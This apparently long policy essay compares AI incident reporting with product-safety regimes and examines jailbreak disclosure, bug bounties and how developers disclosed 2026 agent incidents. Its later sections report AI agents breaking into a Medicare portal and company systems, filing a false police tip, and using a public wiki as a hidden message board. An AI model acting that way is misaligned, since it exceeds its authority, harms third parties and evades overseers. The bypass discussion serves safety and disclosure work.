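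One of the main problems with harm-based AI laws is that somebody has to connect the injury to the chatbot. The crash order avoids this kind of problem by including collisions that were another driver's fault. A similar rule for chatbots could cover any death or hospital stay that a developer learns came soon after a conversation about suicide, whoever was to blame. It would include many deaths that the chatbot did nothing to cause, and investigators would sort them out afterwards.

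NHTSA can act on a small number of cases. In September 2026 it opened an investigation of comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

### Medicines, aviation and software

Drug regulators accept reports of harm that the drug may not have caused. In the United States, a drug company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about an adverse event that is serious and unexpected, meaning the drug's label doesn't already list it. The company reports most other events in periodic batches. Doctors and patients can report events to the FDA voluntarily.

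People can report a harm to the FDA without proving that the drug caused it. A man who has a stroke while taking an allergy pill might have had it anyway, so one such report is weak evidence against the pill. The FDA enters the reports in a public database, with patients' identities removed, and looks for harms that turn up more often than expected. If a drug appears to be causing a harm, the agency can require a new warning, restrict the drug or take it off the market.

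Aviation has separate reporting channels for accidents and for mistakes that hurt nobody. The eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed* requires an aircraft's operator to file a report with the National Transportation Safety Board within ten days of an accident. The board investigates but can't punish anyone. Some lesser incidents require immediate notification, but a full report only if the board asks for one.

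Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report smaller problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to penalise anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who misheard an instruction and climbed to the wrong altitude can therefore admit it, and other pilots can learn that the instruction is easy to mishear.

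The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed software weakness a standard name (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*). A weakness can get a CVE number before any attacker has used it, and can then be given a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The list itself creates no legal duty to report.

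Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected devices and software to report a vulnerability in their product when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must also report severe security incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

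These reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company can choose whether to report a flaw that only a friendly researcher has exploited. The Act is therefore closer to the harm view than the CVE list is, although an attack can trigger the duty to report before anyone has been injured.

### One dangerous answer under six sets of rules

Suppose again that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, this time three times the daily maximum printed on the packet. In one case, the user checks the packet and ignores the advice, and in the other, the user takes the tablets and ends up in intensive care. The developer hears about it in both cases.

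The table treats the chatbot as if it were each kind of product in turn, but few of these rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer usually doesn't market it as a medical device, for example, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a consumer product.

| Rules for | The user ignores the advice | The user needs intensive care | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Report within 30 days | Report within 30 days | The FDA, and the public with some details removed |
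| Consumer products | Report within 24 hours, after an investigation if needed | Report within 24 hours, after an investigation if needed | CPSC, usually in confidence |
| Vehicles | Report within 5 working days, but only after a finding that there is a safety defect | Report within 5 days, as for a crash | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed |
| Medicines | No compulsory report | Report within 15 days if the label doesn't list the harm | The FDA, and the public without the patient's identity |
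| Aviation | Staff may report voluntarily | Operator reports within 10 days | NASA for the voluntary report, the Safety Board for the accident |
| Software | No compulsory report | No compulsory report | No one, unless the developer reports voluntarily |

Only the device and consumer-product rules are likely to require a report when nobody is hurt. California's frontier AI law wouldn't require a report of a single dangerous answer even if it injured someone, and the EU's AI Act would require one only after an injury. A duty to report a dangerous answer that hurt nobody wouldn't be unusual by the standards of the older product rules.

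Under the medicine rule, a harm counts as expected only if the drug's label names it. Chatbots commonly tell users that they can make mistakes, but this general warning doesn't mention overdoses, so a developer shouldn't be able to use it to argue that a mistake leading to an overdose was expected.

Software rules fit this case badly because no attacker is involved. They work better for a bypass that reliably produces attack code. A public list could give the bypass a number before anyone used it to do damage, and a reporting duty like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act would begin once attackers used it to do damage.

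### Finding a signal in noisy reports

A regulator that accepts unproven reports needs a way to tell a real problem from a coincidence. Drug regulators often start with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the same share for other drugs.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention liver failure, and 20,000 reports about other drugs, 100 of which mention liver failure.

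PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 20,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

If the new drug's reports were like those for other drugs, only about five of the 1,000 would mention liver failure. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 4 to 9, so chance is a poor explanation for the other 25. A common screening rule flags a drug if there are at least three reports of the harm, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This drug meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared statistic above 90. Somebody then has to read the 30 reports and look for other causes. For example, doctors might be giving the new drug mainly to people who already have liver disease.

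Drug regulators can compare the share of reports that mention a particular side effect for one drug with the share for other drugs, without knowing how many people take each one. The same method would be very useful for chatbots, because developers publish little about how people use them. A regulator could compare the share of complaints that mention self-harm for one chatbot with the share for its competitors.

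The ratio depends on what people report, so it can change even when the risk doesn't. If a news story led people to report another 1,000 headaches from the new drug, liver failure would make up 30 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 3 even though the drug was just as dangerous. The method also can't detect a harm that every product causes equally. If all chatbots encouraged suicidal users at the same rate, and users reported it equally often, each chatbot would get a ratio of about 1.

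Raw crash totals are easy to misread. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because its cars transmit more data. A maker whose cars record little may never learn about a crash unless the owner calls. Companies also don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars have driven, so a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one. Similarly, a chatbot developer that monitored its product carefully would look worse than a careless competitor, because it would find failures that the competitor missed.

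*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates people's willingness to report AI incidents from the amount of use and how often use causes harm. It compares estimates of how fast harm and use are growing. If harmful conversations double while total conversations triple, the rate of harm per conversation falls by a third. When the data are too poor to tell which is growing faster, the framework leaves the question unclassified.

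Their example shows that a raw count can mean little. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts covering many people.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The number of entries grew sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold, probably almost entirely because of the three broad accounts. Neither figure is a believable measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

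### Whether small reports teach or swamp

Under the crash order, NHTSA expects about 9,574 submissions a year from 110 companies, or roughly 26 a day, and each takes a company about two hours. The agency estimates the total at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. Part of the reduction came from no longer requiring reports of some minor crashes, after NHTSA found that "fender bender" reports were less likely to give it anything to act on. The agency also refused to add near misses, because they would increase the burden on industry.

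NHTSA stopped collecting reports of minor crashes in 2025, which is good evidence that some incidents are too small to be worth reporting. But it had collected those reports for about four years by then, and had read thousands of them and knew which kinds had helped its investigations. AI regulators have no comparable collection, so they would be guessing if they excluded small failures now. It seems better to start with a broad rule and narrow it after a few years, because under a narrow rule the regulator would never learn what it was missing.

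Even so, chatbots would overwhelm a system that required one form for every failure. A large service running GPT-5.6 might produce 860 harassing replies a day. If each report took two hours, the company would need 215 people working eight-hour days to fill in the forms. The recurrence test would remove nearly all of those reports, because such a reply is unlikely to cause a death or serious injury. Developers could report the rest as totals.

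A regulator that hears only about serious harm can miss most safety incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

By another cited estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. In the hospital study, harmless incidents outnumbered harmful ones by only about four to one. The figures come from different research, but if the larger is even roughly right, hospital staff leave most near misses unreported.

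Reporting rates depend heavily on how visible the event is. The full version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites researchers' estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike often leaves a mark, and several people may notice it. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. A dangerous chatbot answer usually has one witness, who may not realise anything is wrong. The developer's monitoring will often be the only other way to find it.

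The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, is the standard example of learning from small mistakes. Since 1975, it has received more than two million confidential reports and revealed hazards that other sources missed. But when the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Confidentiality alone did not persuade most companies to join.

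Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than like railways. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A protected channel for individual employees might still work, since it wouldn't require the whole company to cooperate.

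There is better evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. Research cited by Wei and Heim found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have protected data more carefully to avoid having to file a report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

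The benefit in this case seems to have come from deterrence, not from what officials learned from the reports. The case also suggests that a reportable event should be defined carefully. For example, a chatbot rule that exempted answers from inside the safety margin would give developers a reason to widen the margin on paper.

Software can reduce the work of sorting reports. The AI Incident Database has relied on human editors to decide whether each new report describes an incident it already lists. Russo and colleagues used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents to test programs that compare the meaning of a new report with past incidents and give the editor a ranked list of likely matches. The programs did 15 to 25 percentage points better with full descriptions than with titles alone. A reporting form should therefore leave room for a full account of what happened, even if the rest is tick-boxes.

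### How far the comparison holds

A device maker may sell the same pump for years, but a chatbot developer may change the model, its instructions or its filters every week. The version that gave the harmful answer may no longer exist by the time a 30-day report arrives. The device rules partly address this problem, because a repair doesn't cancel the duty to report and the recurrence test also covers "similar" devices with the same basic design and purpose. A new version of a chatbot would often meet that description. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek, an old bypass worked unchanged on the next model, which is a good reason to assume that a weakness survives an update until someone shows otherwise.

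Developers would need to keep better records than most device makers do. A useful report would include the version, the time and the full conversation, and the developer would have to keep the old version long enough for someone to repeat the test. Frequent updates also weaken the statistics by splitting the reports among versions. If the 1,000 reports in the drug example were spread evenly over ten versions of a chatbot, each version would have only three reports of the harm, the minimum under the usual screening rule.

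Users also provoke many chatbot failures on purpose, which rarely happens with insulin pumps. The FDA wants makers to report deaths and serious injuries caused by users' mistakes, because such mistakes often come from a confusing label or a badly designed control. If a user's error is the only problem and nobody is seriously hurt, the maker only keeps a record. A chatbot developer could cite this rule to argue that it needn't report safeguard bypasses, since users caused them.

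The argument is weak for safeguards, because they exist to resist people who want prohibited answers. Someone who bypasses a safeguard does so deliberately, unlike a patient who presses the wrong button, and that intent doesn't excuse the safeguard's weakness. The software regimes are a better model here, since they treat a weakness as the maker's problem even when only an attacker would trigger it. The device regime fits the painkiller case better, because the user asked an ordinary question in good faith. A single rule for all harmful answers would probably suit one of these cases badly.

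Chatbots' lack of an agreed specification is the hardest difference to deal with. A pump has a stated flow rate, so one that delivers twice as much has malfunctioned. A chatbot has only a usage policy, which its developer can weaken.

Consumer-product law depends less on the maker's promises. Under the regulation quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report*, a product made exactly as planned can still be defective if its design, warnings or instructions create a risk of injury. Under a similar standard, a chatbot that recommended dangerous doses would be defective whatever its developer's policy covered. But the developer would be less certain about what it had to report, and Wei and Heim warn that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting.

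Some answers can be checked against a standard set outside the company. A painkiller's packet gives a maximum dose, for example, so anyone can see whether a chatbot recommended more. A regulator could list such failures in advance, as NHTSA lists air bag deployments and hospital visits among the crash outcomes that companies must report.

A bad reply to a suicidal user is much harder to define, since even the clinicians who rated such replies for OpenAI often disagreed. Developers could report each reply that clearly encourages suicide, and give regulators samples of the doubtful ones until clinicians agree on a better standard.

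## How outside researchers report a bypass to a developer

Product-safety rules mostly cover what companies must report. But outsiders find many chatbot bypasses, and a developer can't repair one until it hears about it. The standard procedure in the software industry is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, the developer repairs the flaw within an agreed time, and the finder then publishes. AI developers use this procedure for ordinary security flaws, such as one that exposes other people's conversations, but most don't extend it to bypasses.

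### Where a finding can go

A researcher who finds a wording that gets Claude to give prohibited answers to many questions about biological weapons can apply to join Anthropic's private *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal bypass. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biology questions to try and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers. Anyone else can report universal bypasses that concern biological threats through Anthropic's public form.

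A researcher who finds wording that gets Fable 5 to help with hacking can report it through the HackerOne programme that Anthropic set up after the June suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the programme pays nothing but is open to everyone.

Researchers report any other bypass of Claude by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of their answers, and lists a separate address for jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bug-bounty rules, posted in May 2026, have the same exclusions but give a different address. Someone who found that Claude would encourage a suicidal user could email Anthropic, but no programme would cover the report.

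OpenAI also concentrates on biology. In July 2026 it made its private biology programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The spring version, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. The company's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), pays for problems such as hijacked AI agents but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

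| Developer | Bypasses it pays for | Where other bypasses can go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal bypasses for biological threats | The Fable 5 programme for hacking, or email |
| OpenAI | Universal bypasses for biology, with occasional exceptions | A feedback form, under its 2024 terms |
| Google | None | Feedback buttons inside its products |
| xAI, now called SpaceXAI | None | Email |

Meta also excludes bypasses from its vulnerability programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A researcher who reports a single harmful answer therefore earns nothing from any of these companies, unless OpenAI makes an exception.

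### Why most programmes exclude bypasses

Google has explained its reasons in the most detail. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, point out that a bypass usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two differently worded bypasses are the same flaw. The number of possible bypasses may also be infinite.

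The argument that a bypass affects only the user's own session holds for a rude reply, but not for a fake nude, which harms someone else. Duplicate reports are a real problem and a reason not to pay people for them, but they don't justify refusing to accept reports. Nobody expects to find every bypass, but the same is true of bugs in large software, and companies still pay people who report those.

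Brown and Jaycox also say that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce the bad behaviour, even with a clear video of it. The staff then don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the answer appears only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is tedious by hand but easy with a script.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks that hijack another person's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. A similar rule for bypasses would save staff a lot of work, but it would exclude broad bypasses that work less often, like the one for library chatbot B.

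OpenAI's 2024 bug-bounty terms give another reason for the exclusion, describing model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly argues that repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Its new AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for other flaws but again excludes bypasses, which Google asks people to report inside its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

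Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools. One was a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and they got no acknowledgement after using it. The other was a form for legal complaints, with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them describe a method rather than a particular bad answer. They also dispute that repairs take a long time, because some techniques can block a whole class of bypasses using a few examples.

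The evidence on repairs is mixed. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT supports Google.

### The Mindgard case

In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI that ChatGPT would produce sexual and gruesome images in response to a prompt that didn't ask for them. Mindgard received an automated reply. The BBC reported the case in June, in a story that MyJoyOnline reprinted. One image showed a dead young woman covered in blood, and another a frightened woman tied up and gagged. All the people in the images were invented adults.

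Mindgard believes that OpenAI tried to block the prompt after the May report, but its researchers easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard says that small further changes still produced disturbing images. The same thing had already happened with a way of putting real people's faces into nude pictures. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers then showed the BBC a new image made with a different approach.

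The order of events suggests that a journalist's call achieved more than the researchers' report, though OpenAI may already have been working on a better repair. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing and benefits from the publicity. But OpenAI, as quoted by the BBC, doesn't explain why it sent only an automated reply to a report of violent sexual imagery.

New images made after a repair show that the repair is incomplete, but it may still have made the prompt succeed less often. If OpenAI had cut the prompt's success rate from nine in ten to one in fifty, Mindgard could still have produced new examples within an hour or so. Neither side gave a success rate, so how much the repair helped is unknown.

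OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty probably would not have covered the original finding, because it involved no real victim and had no single fix. The face-swapping method has a stronger case for an exception, because the image directly harms the person in it. But Mindgard had found another bypass after the first repair, so OpenAI could have argued that this flaw had no specific fix either.

### Who judges the report, and how fast

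Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims for the same in its policy on publicly numbered vulnerabilities, but that policy excludes jailbreaks.

Anthropic has promised to start putting temporary protections in place against the most severe cyber bypasses of Fable 5, such as one that somebody is using to attack power grids, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. It gave no deadline for less severe bypasses, and it decides which ones are severe.

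Self-grading is one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaints. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has better access than most researchers. Even so, he finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

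These two people want to change the system, and their experiences may not be typical. But the programmes' written terms support the complaint about grading. Anthropic scores biology submissions with an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants cannot check the score.

OpenAI can handle reports well when it knows the tester. In 2025 its staff met the UK's AI Security Institute about once a week during work on two new products. OpenAI says it assessed more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, and that some led to engineering fixes. Most researchers have no such meetings, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they had to contact people they knew inside the companies to get attention for their findings.

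They suspect that fear of lawsuits also explains some of the silence, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later walked back its support. Supporting the bill shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that anyone ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring reports is also legally risky, since the researcher keeps a copy of the email.

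### When the finder may publish

Anthropic's rules on publishing differ for cyber and biology bypasses. Researchers who report a cyber bypass of Fable 5 may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Participants in its biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to reveal any bypass, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's NDA for its spring biology programme covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

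Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than risk. After the suspension, Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber bypasses, and it had faced no similar pressure over biology. Their explanation is plausible, but a leaked biology bypass could also do exceptional damage, which is a good reason for stricter rules. That risk doesn't explain why a researcher must stay silent about a bypass that no longer works.

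Both companies give themselves more freedom to publish when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of lesser ones after 45, or once a patch is out. OpenAI may publish if it disagrees with the software's maker about how severe a flaw is or how to patch it. Under OpenAI's NDA, a researcher who had the same disagreement with OpenAI would have to keep quiet.

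Google's stated policy is more generous, and asks for reasonable notice before publication. Brown and Jaycox describe the approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", but Google doesn't pay for reports of bypasses.

The main argument for publishing a bypass is that it puts pressure on the developer, as the Mindgard case suggests. Publication also warns users and lets other developers check their own models. Long secrecy can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find bypasses post them on X instead of signing an NDA. Anthropic has warned that a researcher without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell a bypass on the black market.

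The main argument for delaying publication is that anyone can copy a published prompt, whereas using a published software flaw often takes some programming skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to bypass chatbot safeguards to get help with weapons and attacks. They accept that nobody should post a powerful bypass before the developer fixes it.

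The finder can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the problem without the prompt. The BBC didn't reveal what Mindgard had typed, and its story still warned the public and got a response from OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that would require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let them describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models had the same weakness.

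Outsiders can't check a claim without the prompt. A company could call the finding trivial while the finder calls it catastrophic, much as Anthropic and the government disagreed over Fable 5. An independent reviewer would need to see the evidence in confidence.

### Partial repairs and shared weaknesses

In ordinary software, a patch's release gives the researcher and the developer a natural date for publishing details of the flaw. From then on, an attacker who reads about it can use it only against people who haven't installed the patch. Choosing a date should be even easier for hosted chatbots, because the developer updates its own servers and every user gets the repair at once. Open-weight models are the exception, since the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

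But a chatbot repair often has no clear end. A finder who has to wait until no variation of the bypass works may never get to publish. If the finder publishes the prompt after the first repair, readers may need to edit it only slightly to make it work again, as Mindgard did. OpenAI's 2024 terms set a target of 90 days for letting researchers publish ordinary flaws. A fixed period like this limits the wait but doesn't prevent readers from adapting the published prompt.

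It would help if the finder and the developer agreed in advance on what counts as repaired. The finder could write a few dozen rewordings, give the developer half of them for training, and keep the other half for the final test. The developer should also keep the bypass to test later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra against bypasses from earlier rounds.

Models from different companies can also share a weakness. In July, Mindgard found that its ChatGPT bypass also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). OpenAI's fix did not protect Grok, because each developer has to train its own safeguards. By contrast, one patch can often fix many software products that contain the same faulty code.

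If four developers share a weakness and each independently has an 80% chance of repairing it within 30 days, the chance that all four finish in time is only 41%. Waiting for every repair would let the slowest company delay publication indefinitely, but publishing the prompt on day 30 would probably expose at least one product. The best compromise seems to be publishing a general description on a fixed date and withholding the prompt for longer. Every affected developer would then need to hear about the bypass at the start, and the biology NDAs don't clearly allow a finder to tell a second company.

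### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of this work. It would accept reports all year, grade them with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how many bypasses each model had and how long they took to fix.

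The model for reporting a bypass is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs between researchers and software companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process.

Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to publish how often that happened. They also want permanent programmes that cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI already have them for biology, so the main gap is in other kinds of harm.

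A clearinghouse would deal well with biased grading and shared weaknesses, but it couldn't force anyone to repair a model. In ordinary software, the threat of publication presses slow companies to act. That threat is weakest for the most dangerous bypasses, because no responsible organisation would publish a working route to a biological weapon to punish a missed deadline. In those cases, published repair times would probably put more pressure on developers than the end of an embargo, and a government might have to set a deadline.

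### Safe harbour

Testing a chatbot for bypasses usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports one is also admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for good-faith research or reports.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy (a "safe harbour"), but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who looks for bypasses. OpenAI's 2024 terms were clearer because they explicitly extended the safe harbour to research on model issues, though OpenAI offered no payment for bypasses.

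Rules written for software flaws can also discourage useful tests. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what they need to prove it exists. One bad answer may prove that a bypass exists, but testing whether it is universal can take hundreds more prohibited requests. A good safe harbour would allow those requests within a set limit and ask the researcher to delete the answers afterwards.

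A promise not to sue doesn't protect the researcher's account, either. Someone who sends hundreds of prohibited requests looks like an attacker to an automated monitor. Anthropic avoids this problem in its biology programme by giving participants separate access for authorised testing. Other programmes could do the same for registered researchers, but people who come across a bypass by accident won't have registered. Their protection would have to depend on whether they reported the bypass promptly and kept the harmful material to themselves.

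Better protection would probably lead to more reports, especially from people without an employer's lawyers to defend them. But developers could still send only an automated reply, as OpenAI did to Mindgard and xAI did to Barton-Cooper.

A company also can't guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child abuse material could commit a crime if it does, even with the developer's permission. Only a change in the law could protect that researcher.

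## What developers tell governments and the public

A developer that learns of a failure, from an outside researcher or its own records, has to decide whether to tell anyone else. Usually no law requires it to, so what governments and the public hear depends largely on company policy. The cases with the clearest dates are from 2026 and involve AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In each case, an agent did something to an outside system that it shouldn't have done. These cases are the best evidence of how developers report embarrassing failures, though none began with a chatbot giving someone a harmful answer.

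### How long developers took

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

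OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told Australia at least 29 days later, on September 10, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the message the next afternoon and confirmed on September 15 that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of that nine-day delay, but OpenAI could probably have avoided most of it by phoning a senior official.

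Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23 and complained about both the late notice and the inbox it was sent to. OpenAI apologised six days later. It had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. That is a poor reason to wait when the government has a flaw to fix. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it in those 29 days could have used it too.

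In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for several developers. The exercise used a fictional company that shared a name with a real one, and the model had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July.

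Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that Google had made sure all three companies knew, and that they suffered no damage (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)). Google hadn't told the public because it didn't consider the episode "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises reports by The Verge and the Journal.

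Google may be right about the model's motives, but other people had reasons to want the information. A company that hires the same tester would want to know that its exercises could reach the open internet.

Anthropic was quicker to publish. It started searching its own test records after OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later it disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

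That search covered signs of internet access and break-ins, but a model can also cause trouble by filling in a form. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions banned logging in and entering personal data but not submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its report two days later.

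| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | What led to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | The prime minister's announcement |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, according to the tester | By September 18 | September 18 | A newspaper's questions |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | The company's own search |
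| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | The company's own report |

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine to report it, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event, as California's does, wouldn't have shortened either detection period. It could also give developers a reason not to search their transcripts, since they would only have to report what they found.

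The table can include only cases that became public. It leaves out any break-in that a developer found but didn't report to anyone, so typical practice could be much worse than these dates suggest.

### What OpenAI chooses to publish

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI's handling of two other episodes gives some idea of how it decides which incidents to disclose.

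One involved the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said this case wasn't serious enough to meet its disclosure criterion because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age reports that the agent had tried to get non-public medical data from the institute, failed, and then turned to the Medicare portal. The failed attempt did the institute no harm, but it was the best early sign of what the agent was about to do, and a criterion based on what the agent obtained would exclude it.

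In the other episode, a large group of OpenAI's agents used several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, after Reuters reported it. Hennis (2026) writes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

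Hennis agrees that no shared standard exists for such events, and points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident almost certainly wouldn't cover the wiki. A few agents' posts on an abandoned site aren't serious harm to property. OpenAI therefore now accepts that it should disclose some events even though the law doesn't require it to, a more demanding position than Google took two weeks later.

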